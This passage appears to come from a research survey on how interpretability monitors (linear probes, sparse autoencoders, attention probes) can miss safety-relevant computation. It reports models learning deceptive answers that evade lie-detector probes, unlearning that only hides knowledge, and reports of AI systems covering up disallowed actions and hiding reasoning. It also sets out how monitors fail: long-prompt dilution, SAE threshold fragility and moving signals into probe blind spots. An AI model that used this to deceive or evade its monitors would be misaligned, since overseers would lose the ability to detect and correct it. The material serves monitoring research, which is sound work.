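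*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) also proves an upper limit. For a broad class of problems, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whereas representing m features can take as few as log m neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would take about 20 neurons to represent but more than 4,000 to compute. Computing m features also takes at least on the order of m log m parameters. Finding many kinds of information in the discarded part with a probe is therefore weak evidence of how much the model can compute there.

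How tight these limits are depends on the tool. With 4,096 coordinates, a single probe reads one direction and leaves 4,095 dimensions free. A projection onto ten directions leaves 4,086, so capacity is no real obstacle in either case.

An SAE is more restrictive because its training tends to give a feature to anything strong and common, so whatever stays in the error usually has to be weak or rare. But weak signals can still be readable. Suppose the 4,096-dimensional example, with 50 features of strength 1, also contains a yes-or-no signal with a strength of 0.5 for "yes". The signal accounts for only about 0.5% of the activation's squared length, yet a simple linear readout would get it wrong only about 1% of the time. A chain of 20 such steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, would be entirely correct about 80% of the time. At half the signal strength, each step would fail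 about 13% of the time, and the whole chain would succeed only about 6% of the time.

Storing a single hidden bit is therefore much easier than running a long computation on weak signals. A model could use error correction, but that takes neurons and parameters it could otherwise use for its ordinary work. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* cites experiments by Kong and colleagues (2025) in which reducing interference between features improved performance at a fixed number of parameters, which suggests that crowding more features into the same space hurts performance. In a model with billions of parameters, the effect of a small hidden computation on ordinary work could still be negligible.

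These constructions prove that suitable networks exist, but trained networks may not resemble them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, separately discusses the gap between the existence of such constructions and their use in trained networks, and a dispute about compressed computation. The calculations above also assume random directions. A trained model could arrange its directions to reduce interference among features that often occur together, so it might do better than calculated.

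### Influence and computation

Some of the evidence that the discarded part can affect behaviour comes from internal states that researchers deliberately looked for. The main objection is that such a state shows only that the discarded part can influence the model, not that a trained model computes anything there.

The objection is correct but limited. An activation has thousands of dimensions, and a search can find combinations of values that never occur when the model runs normally. Shi and colleagues give a similar warning about their image experiments. The direction they added came from the unedited model, so it supplied information about the erased concept and could make the concept appear even when the prompt did not mention it. Their results therefore cannot show how much information about the concept the edited model retained.

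However, the objection does not apply to the membership and harmful-intent results, which come from activations that models produce on ordinary text, or to the finding that SAE errors improve next-word predictions. These results show that the discarded part normally contains readable information and that models use some of it. They do not show that the discarded part drives a safety-relevant behaviour, and none of them reveals a whole computation there.

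States found by deliberate search are still informative because they show that later layers respond to the discarded part. If later layers ignored it, a computation moved there could not affect the model's output. These states don't show whether training would ever move a computation there, which depends on the pressures that training creates.

A model might also need to hide only a single yes-or-no signal that switches between two kinds of behaviour, as in the variance example, while the rest of the computation stays visible. Kazei's refusals worked somewhat like this. Forcing the model to begin with a typical refusal phrase made it actually refuse roughly one time in three, about as often as changing its activations did. The activations seem to have determined how the answer opened, with the rest following from the words already written.

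If a model stored its recognition of a test as one weak signal, an SAE could miss that signal even if it had features for everything the model did afterwards. A monitor that looked only for test recognition would then fail, but one that looked for the resulting deception would have a better chance, because planning and writing a deceptive answer takes many steps, and the SAE would have to miss all of them.

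## What training pressure could move computation there

The part of an activation that an interpretability tool discards can hold a weak signal, and later layers respond to what is there. But a computation is unlikely to end up there without some pressure. Developers could create that pressure by training a model directly on a monitor's score. They could also train many candidates, or save many versions of one model, and keep those that score well. Training on behaviour alone might accidentally have the same effect. A model that suspects a monitor is reading its activations might also try to change them while it works.

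### Training on a lie detector's verdicts

Developers have a financial reason to use monitors in training, because people who can spot a subtle lie are expensive and a probe costs very little to run. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests what happens when a probe decides which answers get an expensive review.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

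Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe to detect lies from activations in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5% of the data, and ran it on the rest. A lie the probe missed was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a lie the probe caught −1. The points represent the preferences of cheap reviewers, who prefer a lie they don't recognise, and careful reviewers, who check whatever the probe flags.

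Suppose the probe catches a share t of all lies. A model that lies without regard to the probe then earns an average of

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

This beats the 1 point for honesty only if t is below one third. The probes caught about 35% of lies at the strictest setting and usually far more, so lying indiscriminately rarely scored better than honesty. To score higher by lying, a model had to learn which lies the probe would miss.

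The researchers turned the points into preferences between answers and trained models on them in two ways. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes eight answers to each question and learns from the ones that a separate reward model scores highest. With DPO, it learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset and never tries out answers of its own. Three of the trained models gave these results on 100 test questions:

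| Training method | Lies the probe caught | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

For comparison, the original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, often because the prompt told it to or because the lie was harmless.

The probe's accuracy made the largest difference. With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the probe caught fewer than roughly 70–75% of them, probably because an accurate probe leaves too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what they have in common. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more precise information about each answer, deception persisted at higher probe accuracy. A more capable system might therefore learn to exploit errors that were too rare for these models to learn from.

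The second condition was how far the model could drift from its starting point. GRPO maximises

reward − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the penalty for differing from it. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a large β brought lying close to zero. With a probe that caught about 91%, β mattered much less. At the lowest values of β, the answers also became repetitive and formulaic, which ordinary testing would probably have revealed. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could rely on this penalty, because modern training methods use ever smaller values of β.

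The third condition was exploration. With DPO, the lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic levels of probe accuracy, presumably because a model that never generates its own answers during training has little chance to learn which ones get past the probe. The original model lied at a similar rate, so DPO mostly avoided making the model worse.

In these experiments, training on a monitor's verdicts sometimes produced evasion and sometimes did not. The probe always read the original model's activations, not those of the model in training. The trained models evaded it through their choice of words, so the results are not evidence that a model moved a computation to a different part of its own activations. Many of the evasive lies scored well above truthful answers but below the detection threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

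The results suggest that a tool's approximations could encourage evasion indirectly, by weakening the detector. Cundy and Gleave also built a detector from 1,598 SAE features with labels related to deception. Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the probe on full activations. If a detector misses more lies because its SAE discards information, training against it is more likely to reward evasion.

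### Why a frozen copy changes the incentive

Suppose a linear probe scores a text y during training. If it reads the activations of the model in training, which has weights θ, the score is

w · h_θ(y) + b.

The model can lower this score by writing a different text or by representing the same text differently. The second option is the one that could move a computation into the discarded part. If the probe instead reads a frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ₀, the score is

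w · h_θ₀(y) + b.

Now θ affects the score only through the text. Changing the model's activations without changing its text doesn't affect the score, so the monitor creates no direct pressure to hide anything inside the model. It still creates pressure to find wording that the frozen copy represents as honest, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to make fewer factual errors. One set of probes flagged claims that were probably false, and the model had to stand by, retract or correct each one. Other probes, on a frozen copy of the model, graded the retractions and corrections, and these grades formed part of the reward.

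The full system reduced false claims by 58%, according to a separate model that checked them by searching the web. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote. Without any such help, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims than the original. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the drop didn't come from saying less.

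Prasad and colleagues then tested whether training had damaged the probes that supplied the reward. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same. Goodfire, the company behind the research, argues in *Features as Rewards*, a post about the paper, that it was far easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations.

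This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run, and the company was assessing its own method. To find out how much the frozen copy contributed, researchers would need to compare this run with one in which the probes read the model being trained. Factual errors may also be an easy case, because a model usually has no reason to preserve them.

A frozen copy is also limited because it represents how the original model would interpret the text, not why the trained model wrote it. If training gave the model a new motive that left no trace in its wording, the frozen copy could not detect that motive. The further the trained model drifts from the original, the less the copy reveals about it. To learn more, a developer would need to read the trained model's own activations.

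### The dispute over using internals in training

Critics want developers to keep interpretability tools out of training, so that they have at least one test the model was never trained to pass. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations. If the developer also trains on activations, a clean result there could mean that the model has improved or that it now represents the same bad behaviour differently. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises the concern that optimization pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Cundy and Gleave recount a precedent involving written reasoning, an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, and the model's reasoning changed in ways that avoided triggering the monitor.

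*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research into training on activations. It argues that all training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that there is no obvious reason why behaviour is an acceptable target but activations are not. Activations might even reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew it was being watched. Training also tends to find the easiest way to improve a score, so a monitor that can be fooled is still good enough if learning to fool it is harder than learning to behave well.

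Both sides accept that a model may get around a monitor if that is the easiest way to do well. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's Tom McGrath believes training will always get around attempts to block what it rewards, so developers should make the desired behaviour easier to learn instead. Cundy and Gleave's results fit this view, since the same reward scheme produced honest or deceptive models depending on how hard the probe was to fool.

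The disagreement is partly about which methods do the most damage. Developers can calculate exactly how to adjust the model's weights to lower a probe's score, or they can use the score only as a reward, which gives the model less precise information. *It Is Reasonable* treats the reward method as less worrying. One commenter expects the opposite, because precise adjustments might fool only that probe, while a reward could teach the model to avoid many probes. Another notes that an ordinary reward model is much like a linear probe on its last layer, and that developers have trained on such models without obvious harm to interpretability.

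*It Is Reasonable* raises more concern about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. A fixed probe reads one direction, so a model that learns to avoid it may still have the same information along another direction, where a new probe could find it. If developers keep replacing the probe, the model can keep the probe's score low only by making the information hard for any such probe to read. Of the methods discussed, retraining creates the most direct pressure to move information into the part that all linear probes discard. A commenter doubts that retraining is riskier, and the essay treats this as a question for experiments.

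One critic expects companies to adopt any useful training method unless someone has shown that it makes activations harder to interpret. That would be risky, because a company that hadn't kept a monitor out of training might never find out that a method had this effect.

### Choosing the models that pass

A developer can also leave a monitor out of training and use it only to decide which finished models to keep. This puts optimization pressure on the choice of model, but not on any one model's weights.

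*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a calculation to show why this matters. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models and only 100 have the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of these good models and 10% of the 900 bad ones. This leaves 90 good models and 90 bad ones, so selection raises the share of good models from 10% to 50%.

In the same calculation, the bad models that the test misses made up 9% of the original group but make up half of the models that pass. Selection concentrated the models whose problems the test can't detect, without making any model's problems harder to detect. Running the same test again after release would help little, since every remaining bad model has already passed it.

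The essay argues that training on the test would be worse. It assumes that every bad model that fails is only a small adjustment away from a bad model that passes. Training would then probably make that adjustment, and the share of good models would stay near 10%. The essay concludes that training on such a detector is doomed. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. Models trained against an accurate probe became mostly honest, so the essay's assumption doesn't hold for every monitor.

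Selection is weaker than training partly because it conveys less information about the monitor. Choosing one of 100 models provides at most log₂ 100 bits (about 6.6), while training on the monitor's score can provide new information at each of thousands of steps.

Repeated selection is more powerful if each round starts from the previous winners. If 1% of models have a quirk that raises their chance of passing from 50% to 60%, and their successors inherit it, each round multiplies the odds that a surviving model has the quirk by 1.2. About 6% of the models have it after 10 rounds, and about 49% after 25. A developer would create this kind of pressure by repeatedly saving several versions of a model, keeping the one with the best monitor score and continuing training from there, though real models may not pass on such quirks so reliably.

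The benefit of selection also depends on how common good models are and how well the test identifies them. If 1% of models are good and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, selection raises their share to only about 2%. A commenter adds that attempts to train a good model may succeed or fail together, in which case choosing among them achieves little.

A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, 81 of the 90 good models and 9 of the 90 bad ones pass it, so 90% of the models that pass both tests are good. Two tools that discard the same information could make the same mistakes, and the second would then catch almost none of the bad models that the first missed.

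*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects to a sharp division between training and testing, because ordinary training objectives already correlate with many signs of good or bad goals. It recommends training on some of these signs and keeping others in reserve.

### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

Most fine-tuning involves no interpretability tool, so nothing directly rewards the model for avoiding one. Fine-tuning could still create features that an existing dictionary doesn't cover. Developers would then see less of the model's computation, even though no one had tried to hide it.

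*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this. It compared base models with versions fine-tuned for chat, using SAEs trained only on the base models. The SAEs reconstructed both sets of activations about equally well, although individual features became active on different inputs. For example, some existing features began to activate on harmful requests in the chat model, and interventions confirmed that these features play a role in refusals. Fine-tuning thus seems to have recombined existing concepts more than it added new ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) likewise concludes that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in earlier training.

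*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Prasanth K measured how four sets of added weights changed the activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then passed only those changes through an SAE trained on the original model. At every layer tested, the reconstruction error was larger than the change itself. New SAEs trained on the changes had errors 46–86% smaller, and their features pointed in very different directions from those of the original SAE.

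This evidence has serious weaknesses. The original SAE had learned to reconstruct whole activations, and a change in an activation is a different kind of vector. An SAE applies thresholds, so its output for a change δ usually differs from the change in its output:

SAE(δ) ≠ SAE(h + δ) − SAE(h).

The SAE might therefore fail on δ alone but still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations well.

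The comparison of directions is also hard to interpret. For each feature in a new SAE, Prasanth K looked for the closest match among 16,384 original features, and the median cosine was about 0.066. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have about the same cosine, but the study uses 0 as its baseline, which is the expected cosine for one random pair. The new features could be unrelated to the old ones, or most of the new SAE's directions might have stayed close to their random starting values. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison between two SAEs trained on the same base model. The fine-tuned models also gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so there was no new behaviour for new features to explain.

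*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) avoids the first problem by passing whole activations through the SAE. Chopra fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model on four separate tasks. In a late layer, activations before and after safety training pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.980, but the cosine between their SAE feature strengths was only 0.707. For a task about logical relations between sentences, the figures were 0.960 and 0.557.

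These results are compatible with those of Galichin and colleagues, since the same features can become active on different inputs. This is still a problem for a monitor that relies on labels from before fine-tuning, because a feature may activate in new situations afterwards even if the SAE reconstructs activations as well as before. Chopra also cites earlier work in which SAEs reconstructed activations less well after fine-tuning, so the extent of feature reuse may vary between models.

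The evidence for reuse is stronger, but fine-tuning could still have added a small new signal while leaving overall reconstruction quality similar, because a yes-or-no decision can depend on a tiny share of the variance. To detect such a signal, researchers would have to test whether the reconstruction error now matters more for the behaviour that fine-tuning changed.

### When models seem to forget

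Unlearning is a clearer example of how a model can pass a test without losing the underlying ability. Developers try to remove dangerous knowledge by training a model to forget a collection of texts on a subject, then test it with questions about that subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge.

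After unlearning, a model can look ignorant on a multiple-choice test because it no longer picks the right letter. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

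One explanation, from *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, is that most unlearning methods barely change a model's weights, so the structures behind an ability survive and only their connection to the output weakens. Removing the ability would take a much larger reorganisation of the network. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a separate controlled study, also found that models can seem to forget information without it becoming hard to recover.

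Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning introduce substantial new information into the model, so researchers may mistake newly taught knowledge for knowledge that survived unlearning. Comparing answer probabilities avoids this problem because it involves no further training.

Unlearning supports part of the third premise, that some pressure favours moving computation into the discarded part, because it shows that training can change a model's test score while leaving the underlying ability in place. But the test in this case measured behaviour, and the ability became harder to see in the model's answers, not in its activations. Shone and Dunlap could look at individual neurons to study how the knowledge was concealed. This is fairly hopeful for white-box monitoring, because the internal tools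 remained useful where the behavioural test failed.

### Deliberate control by the model

A model might also change its activations on purpose during a conversation, without any change to its weights. To evade a monitor this way, it would have to suspect that the monitor exists, have some idea of which activations the monitor reads, and control them while still carrying out the hidden task. It would normally have no feedback, since a model in use doesn't have access to its monitor's score.

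Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. But these cover-ups involved outward behaviour, and a model can hide an action without controlling its activations.

There is some evidence that instructions can influence what a model represents internally. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item, Claude represented it mainly in the part of the activation that the Jacobian lens describes. This is far from evasion, because the model was not trying to conceal the thought. If deliberate control mainly affects concepts that a model can report, it might be least effective in the part that the lens discards, but the experiment did not test this.

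Models are also doing more of their thinking where monitors that read their written reasoning can't see it. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This can happen without any intention to hide, because a more capable model may need to write down fewer steps.

None of the training experiments above tested whether a safety-relevant computation had moved from the part of the activations that a tool keeps to the part it discards. The closest result comes from Shi and colleagues' study of image generators, where an SAE trained before a concept-erasing edit seems to have discarded part of the edit's effect. The generators were not trained against the SAE, but the discarded part helped suppress a concept and did not carry out a hidden computation.

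## How probes and other internal monitors perform under test

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all use probes as monitors, so test results now come from deployed systems as well as laboratory experiments. A monitor may miss something in these tests because the model represents it in the part of the activation that the monitor discards. But monitors also fail for more ordinary reasons, and few published tests can show which kind of failure occurred.

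### One number per activation

A linear probe is the most severe approximation among these tools. It keeps only the score w·h + b, whereas an SAE keeps dozens of feature strengths and a natural language autoencoder keeps a few paragraphs. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method and describes it as measuring only how well a linear classifier can separate categories at a given layer. The advantages of this simplicity are that training a probe can't get stuck in a poor solution and doesn't change the model.

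A linear probe cannot extract some information from a model's activations, even with perfect training data. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the model is being deceptive if exactly one of them is +1. Each coordinate averages 0 in both deceptive and honest cases, and no linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly. A probe that first passes the activation through a small neural network can classify all four correctly, but its extra flexibility also gives it more ways to learn accidental patterns.

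Developers can also change the activations instead of the probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes "prompted probing", in which the model receives a description of the monitoring task and a linear probe reads the resulting activations. The model then does some of the analysis itself, which could let the probe detect information it would otherwise miss.

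### Combining scores from many tokens

A monitor usually has to judge a whole text, so it must combine the scores of many tokens, and this step discards more information. The simplest method is to average them:

score = (1/n) × Σ w·hⱼ,

where n is the number of tokens and hⱼ is the activation of token j. Suppose each harmless token scores −1 and a harmful request consists of 20 tokens that each score +5. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is +0.2, and a monitor with a threshold of 0 raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9999, almost exactly what it would be without the request.

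Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms. If every harmless token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring too high, independently of the others, a harmless prompt would trigger the monitor about 1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and almost always at 900,000. One compromise is to take the highest score after smoothing, for example with a moving average in which each new token counts for half.

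An attention probe learns which tokens to count:

score = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(q·yⱼ).

Here yⱼ is the token's activation after a small neural network has processed it, q determines the token's weight, and v determines its score. Such a probe can have several heads, each with its own q and v, so it can look for several patterns and add the results into one number.

In a long prompt, the other tokens can still outweigh a short request. If one important token has a weight of 3,000 and every other token has a weight of 1, the important token gets 75% of the total weight in a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, but about 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

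### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared how well these designs detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash while the model processes the user's input. Harmful requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble ordinary security work, so the comparison included harmless lookalikes, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened.

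The researchers also tested long prompts, made by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained all but one of the probes below on shorter texts only. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

They developed two designs for long prompts. In one, called MultiMax, each head keeps only its highest-scoring token. The other, which they selected for further experiments, calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest. The table compares this rolling probe with other probes and with two language models that read the text of the prompt:

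| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
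| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The designs differ much less on short attacks than on long ones, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have had little warning that two of these probes would miss nearly every attack in long prompts.

The overall error can also hide a high miss rate on long attacks. It covers nine kinds of test data and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since attacks are rare and false alarms affect ordinary users. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, yet its overall error was slightly lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model that missed 55%. Average errors for circuits had the same problem.

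Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling probe did almost as well without long prompts. A probe's design mattered much more than its starting point. An automated search through about 2,500 designs independently found probes similar to MultiMax.

The rolling probe had more trouble with conversations that began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns. It missed 26% of these, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, but less than 1% of ordinary short prompts.

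Probes are attractive mainly because they need little compute. They reuse activations that the model computes anyway, so a probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model that reads the same text. Kramár and colleagues therefore propose a cascade with two thresholds, which accepts the probe's result if its score is very low or very high and sends uncertain cases to a language model. The cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone when Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of the prompts, though the error bars were wide.

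### Anthropic's classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade for Claude that also starts with a probe. It watches for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike Google's probes, it judges the model's replies as well as the user's requests, and it reads every layer instead of one. Its score for a token is

score = Σ w(ℓ)·h(ℓ) + b,

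where the sum runs over the layers. This is equivalent to adding up a separate linear probe for each layer, so a signal that appears in only some layers can still contribute.

The probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get around the safeguards. It performed worse when it read fewer layers, but reading all of them still takes little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, whereas even a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

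The probe has to score each reply while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, because the same words appear with both labels. The researchers instead gave the most weight to tokens to which the probe assigned the highest probability of harm. They also averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that a single odd token would not cause an entire exchange to be classed as harmful. Both changes improved performance, and the combination worked best.

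If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also evaluates the exchange, and the system averages the two scores with nearly equal weights. On attempted attacks, the scores of the probe and this classifier agreed less than those of two text-reading classifiers, which probably explains why adding the probe helped more than adding a second text-reading classifier. The probe was trained partly on labels from another Claude-based classifier, so the two monitors could still share blind spots from their training data.

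In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version that ran a language model on every exchange.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts to defeat the system. They found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions. An older system had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result is good, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate the improvement precisely.

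Google's and Anthropic's error rates are hard to compare because the companies tested different dangers and only Anthropic's monitor could read the reply. Both systems look mainly for misuse by people. A user who wants instructions for a weapon needs the model to understand the request, which leaves traces in its activations. These tests provide much less evidence about whether a probe can detect a model's own hidden aims.

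### When SAE labels are less stable than activations

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that small changes to an input could change the concepts an SAE identified while barely changing the model's own activations. Monitors built on SAE features can fail in this way, and linear probes are less prone to it.

A small change in activation can remove a feature from an SAE's output because the encoder applies thresholds. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1. If its strength falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the SAE outputs 0 for it, and a label such as "harmful request" disappears from the list of active features. The score of a linear probe along the same direction would change by only 0.02, though the probe's classification could also flip if the score was already close to the alarm threshold.

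TopK SAEs have a similar problem because they keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. If two candidates for the last slot are almost equally strong, a tiny change can determine which one is kept.

Such a failure is evidence that the SAE's labels are fragile, not that the model has moved a computation. A monitor could partly avoid the problem by using pre-threshold feature strengths.

### Results of attempts to defeat monitors

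Kramár and colleagues report that neither their probes nor the language models they tested were robust to attackers who adapt to the defence. They cite Nasr and colleagues, who found that such attackers can get past most existing defences for language models. They also cite Youstra and colleagues, who found that probes held up better than language-model monitors when requests were in cipher. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text-reading classifier held up better than either part alone.

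Probes had mixed results in Cundy and Gleave's training runs, and SAE features were unreliable in Cui and colleagues' tests. Combinations of monitors seem to be most robust when the monitors make different mistakes, but there are too few studies to be sure.

Most of these tests varied only the inputs and left the model's weights unchanged. They can show that some inputs lead a model to do something the monitor misses, but not that training would shift the model's computation into the monitor's blind spots.

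### Three reasons a probe can fail

A probe may have learned the wrong cue, in which case its direction w never matched the property its builder cared about. If harmful examples in the training data are longer or more technical than harmless ones, the probe can get a high score by detecting length or technical language. The harmless lookalikes in Google's tests help detect this problem. The rolling probe flagged 6.7% of short lookalikes, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so it seems to respond partly to the topic of security. Anthropic's probe likewise flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text-reading classifiers did.

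A probe may also fail because the inputs have changed. The cue it relies on may work in the kind of text it was trained on but be unreliable or too diluted in other kinds. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that models' internal representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. If so, rewording an input could weaken the signal inside the model itself for any probe that uses these representations, even though the model has learned nothing about the probe.

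Finally, training may have moved the signal to where the probe cannot detect it. Only this supports the idea that optimization pressure can drive safety-relevant computation into the part a tool discards. Suppose the average activations for deceptive and honest answers differ by a distance g along some direction. A probe whose weight vector has length one registers a gap of

g × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between that direction and w. If training turns the direction from 0 to 60 degrees away from w, the gap halves. At 90 degrees, it disappears for this probe, although a new probe could still find it at full size.

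All three failures produce the same missed alarm, but researchers can distinguish them with the right comparisons:

1. Run the old probe on the same texts in the original model and the trained model. If it fails in both, the problem is the cue or the inputs. If it works in the original model and fails in the trained one, the model's representation has changed.
2. Train a new probe on the trained model's activations. If the new probe works, the information is still there in a different form. If it fails, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form or layer that the new probe can't read.
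3. Check that the unwanted behaviour is still there.
4. Repeat the training without the monitor. Representations can shift during any fine-tuning, so the shift must be larger or more targeted when the monitor influences training.

Even then, researchers would need to change the activations along the new probe's direction to find out whether the model uses the information.

Google's long-prompt results show a probe failing because its inputs changed. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of long attacks, but the same design missed only 1.3% after training on long prompts. Both versions read the same layer of the same unchanged model, so the information must have been available to both, and the first version failed because of how it combined tokens.

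A moved signal cannot explain the failures in Cundy and Gleave's experiments either, because their probe ran on a frozen copy of the original model. Prasad and colleagues came closer to the right test by running their probes on both the original and the trained model, and they found no sign that the signal had moved.

Other researchers found that training against deception detectors in a realistic coding environment led some models to change their internal representations in ways that evaded the detectors. Combining a detector penalty with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this. The result supports the third premise, that some pressure favours moving computation into the discarded part, at least for the detectors used in training. It is weaker evidence about monitoring in general, because evading a single direction is much easier than evading an SAE, a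 text description and a fresh probe at the same time.

The deployment studies by Kramár and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues neither support nor contradict this finding, because neither involved training a model against its probes and so neither could have shown a signal moving under that pressure. Their low error rates therefore shouldn't reassure a developer who plans to use the same probe as both a training signal and a monitor.

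### Monitoring in December 2026

Developers now mostly use internal monitors as one layer among several. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. Above them are a model that reviews activity, an AI agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation, and people who respond. A detection the probes miss is especially important if the higher layers examine only what the probes flag.

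Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, the approach behind natural language autoencoders. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even so, one of the main areas of work for Anthropic's interpretability team is monitoring for misalignment that models don't express in words.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's tests mainly concern monitors that read a model's actions or written reasoning, so they provide little evidence of how well probes work, but the results are relevant to how much developers will need probes.

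凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

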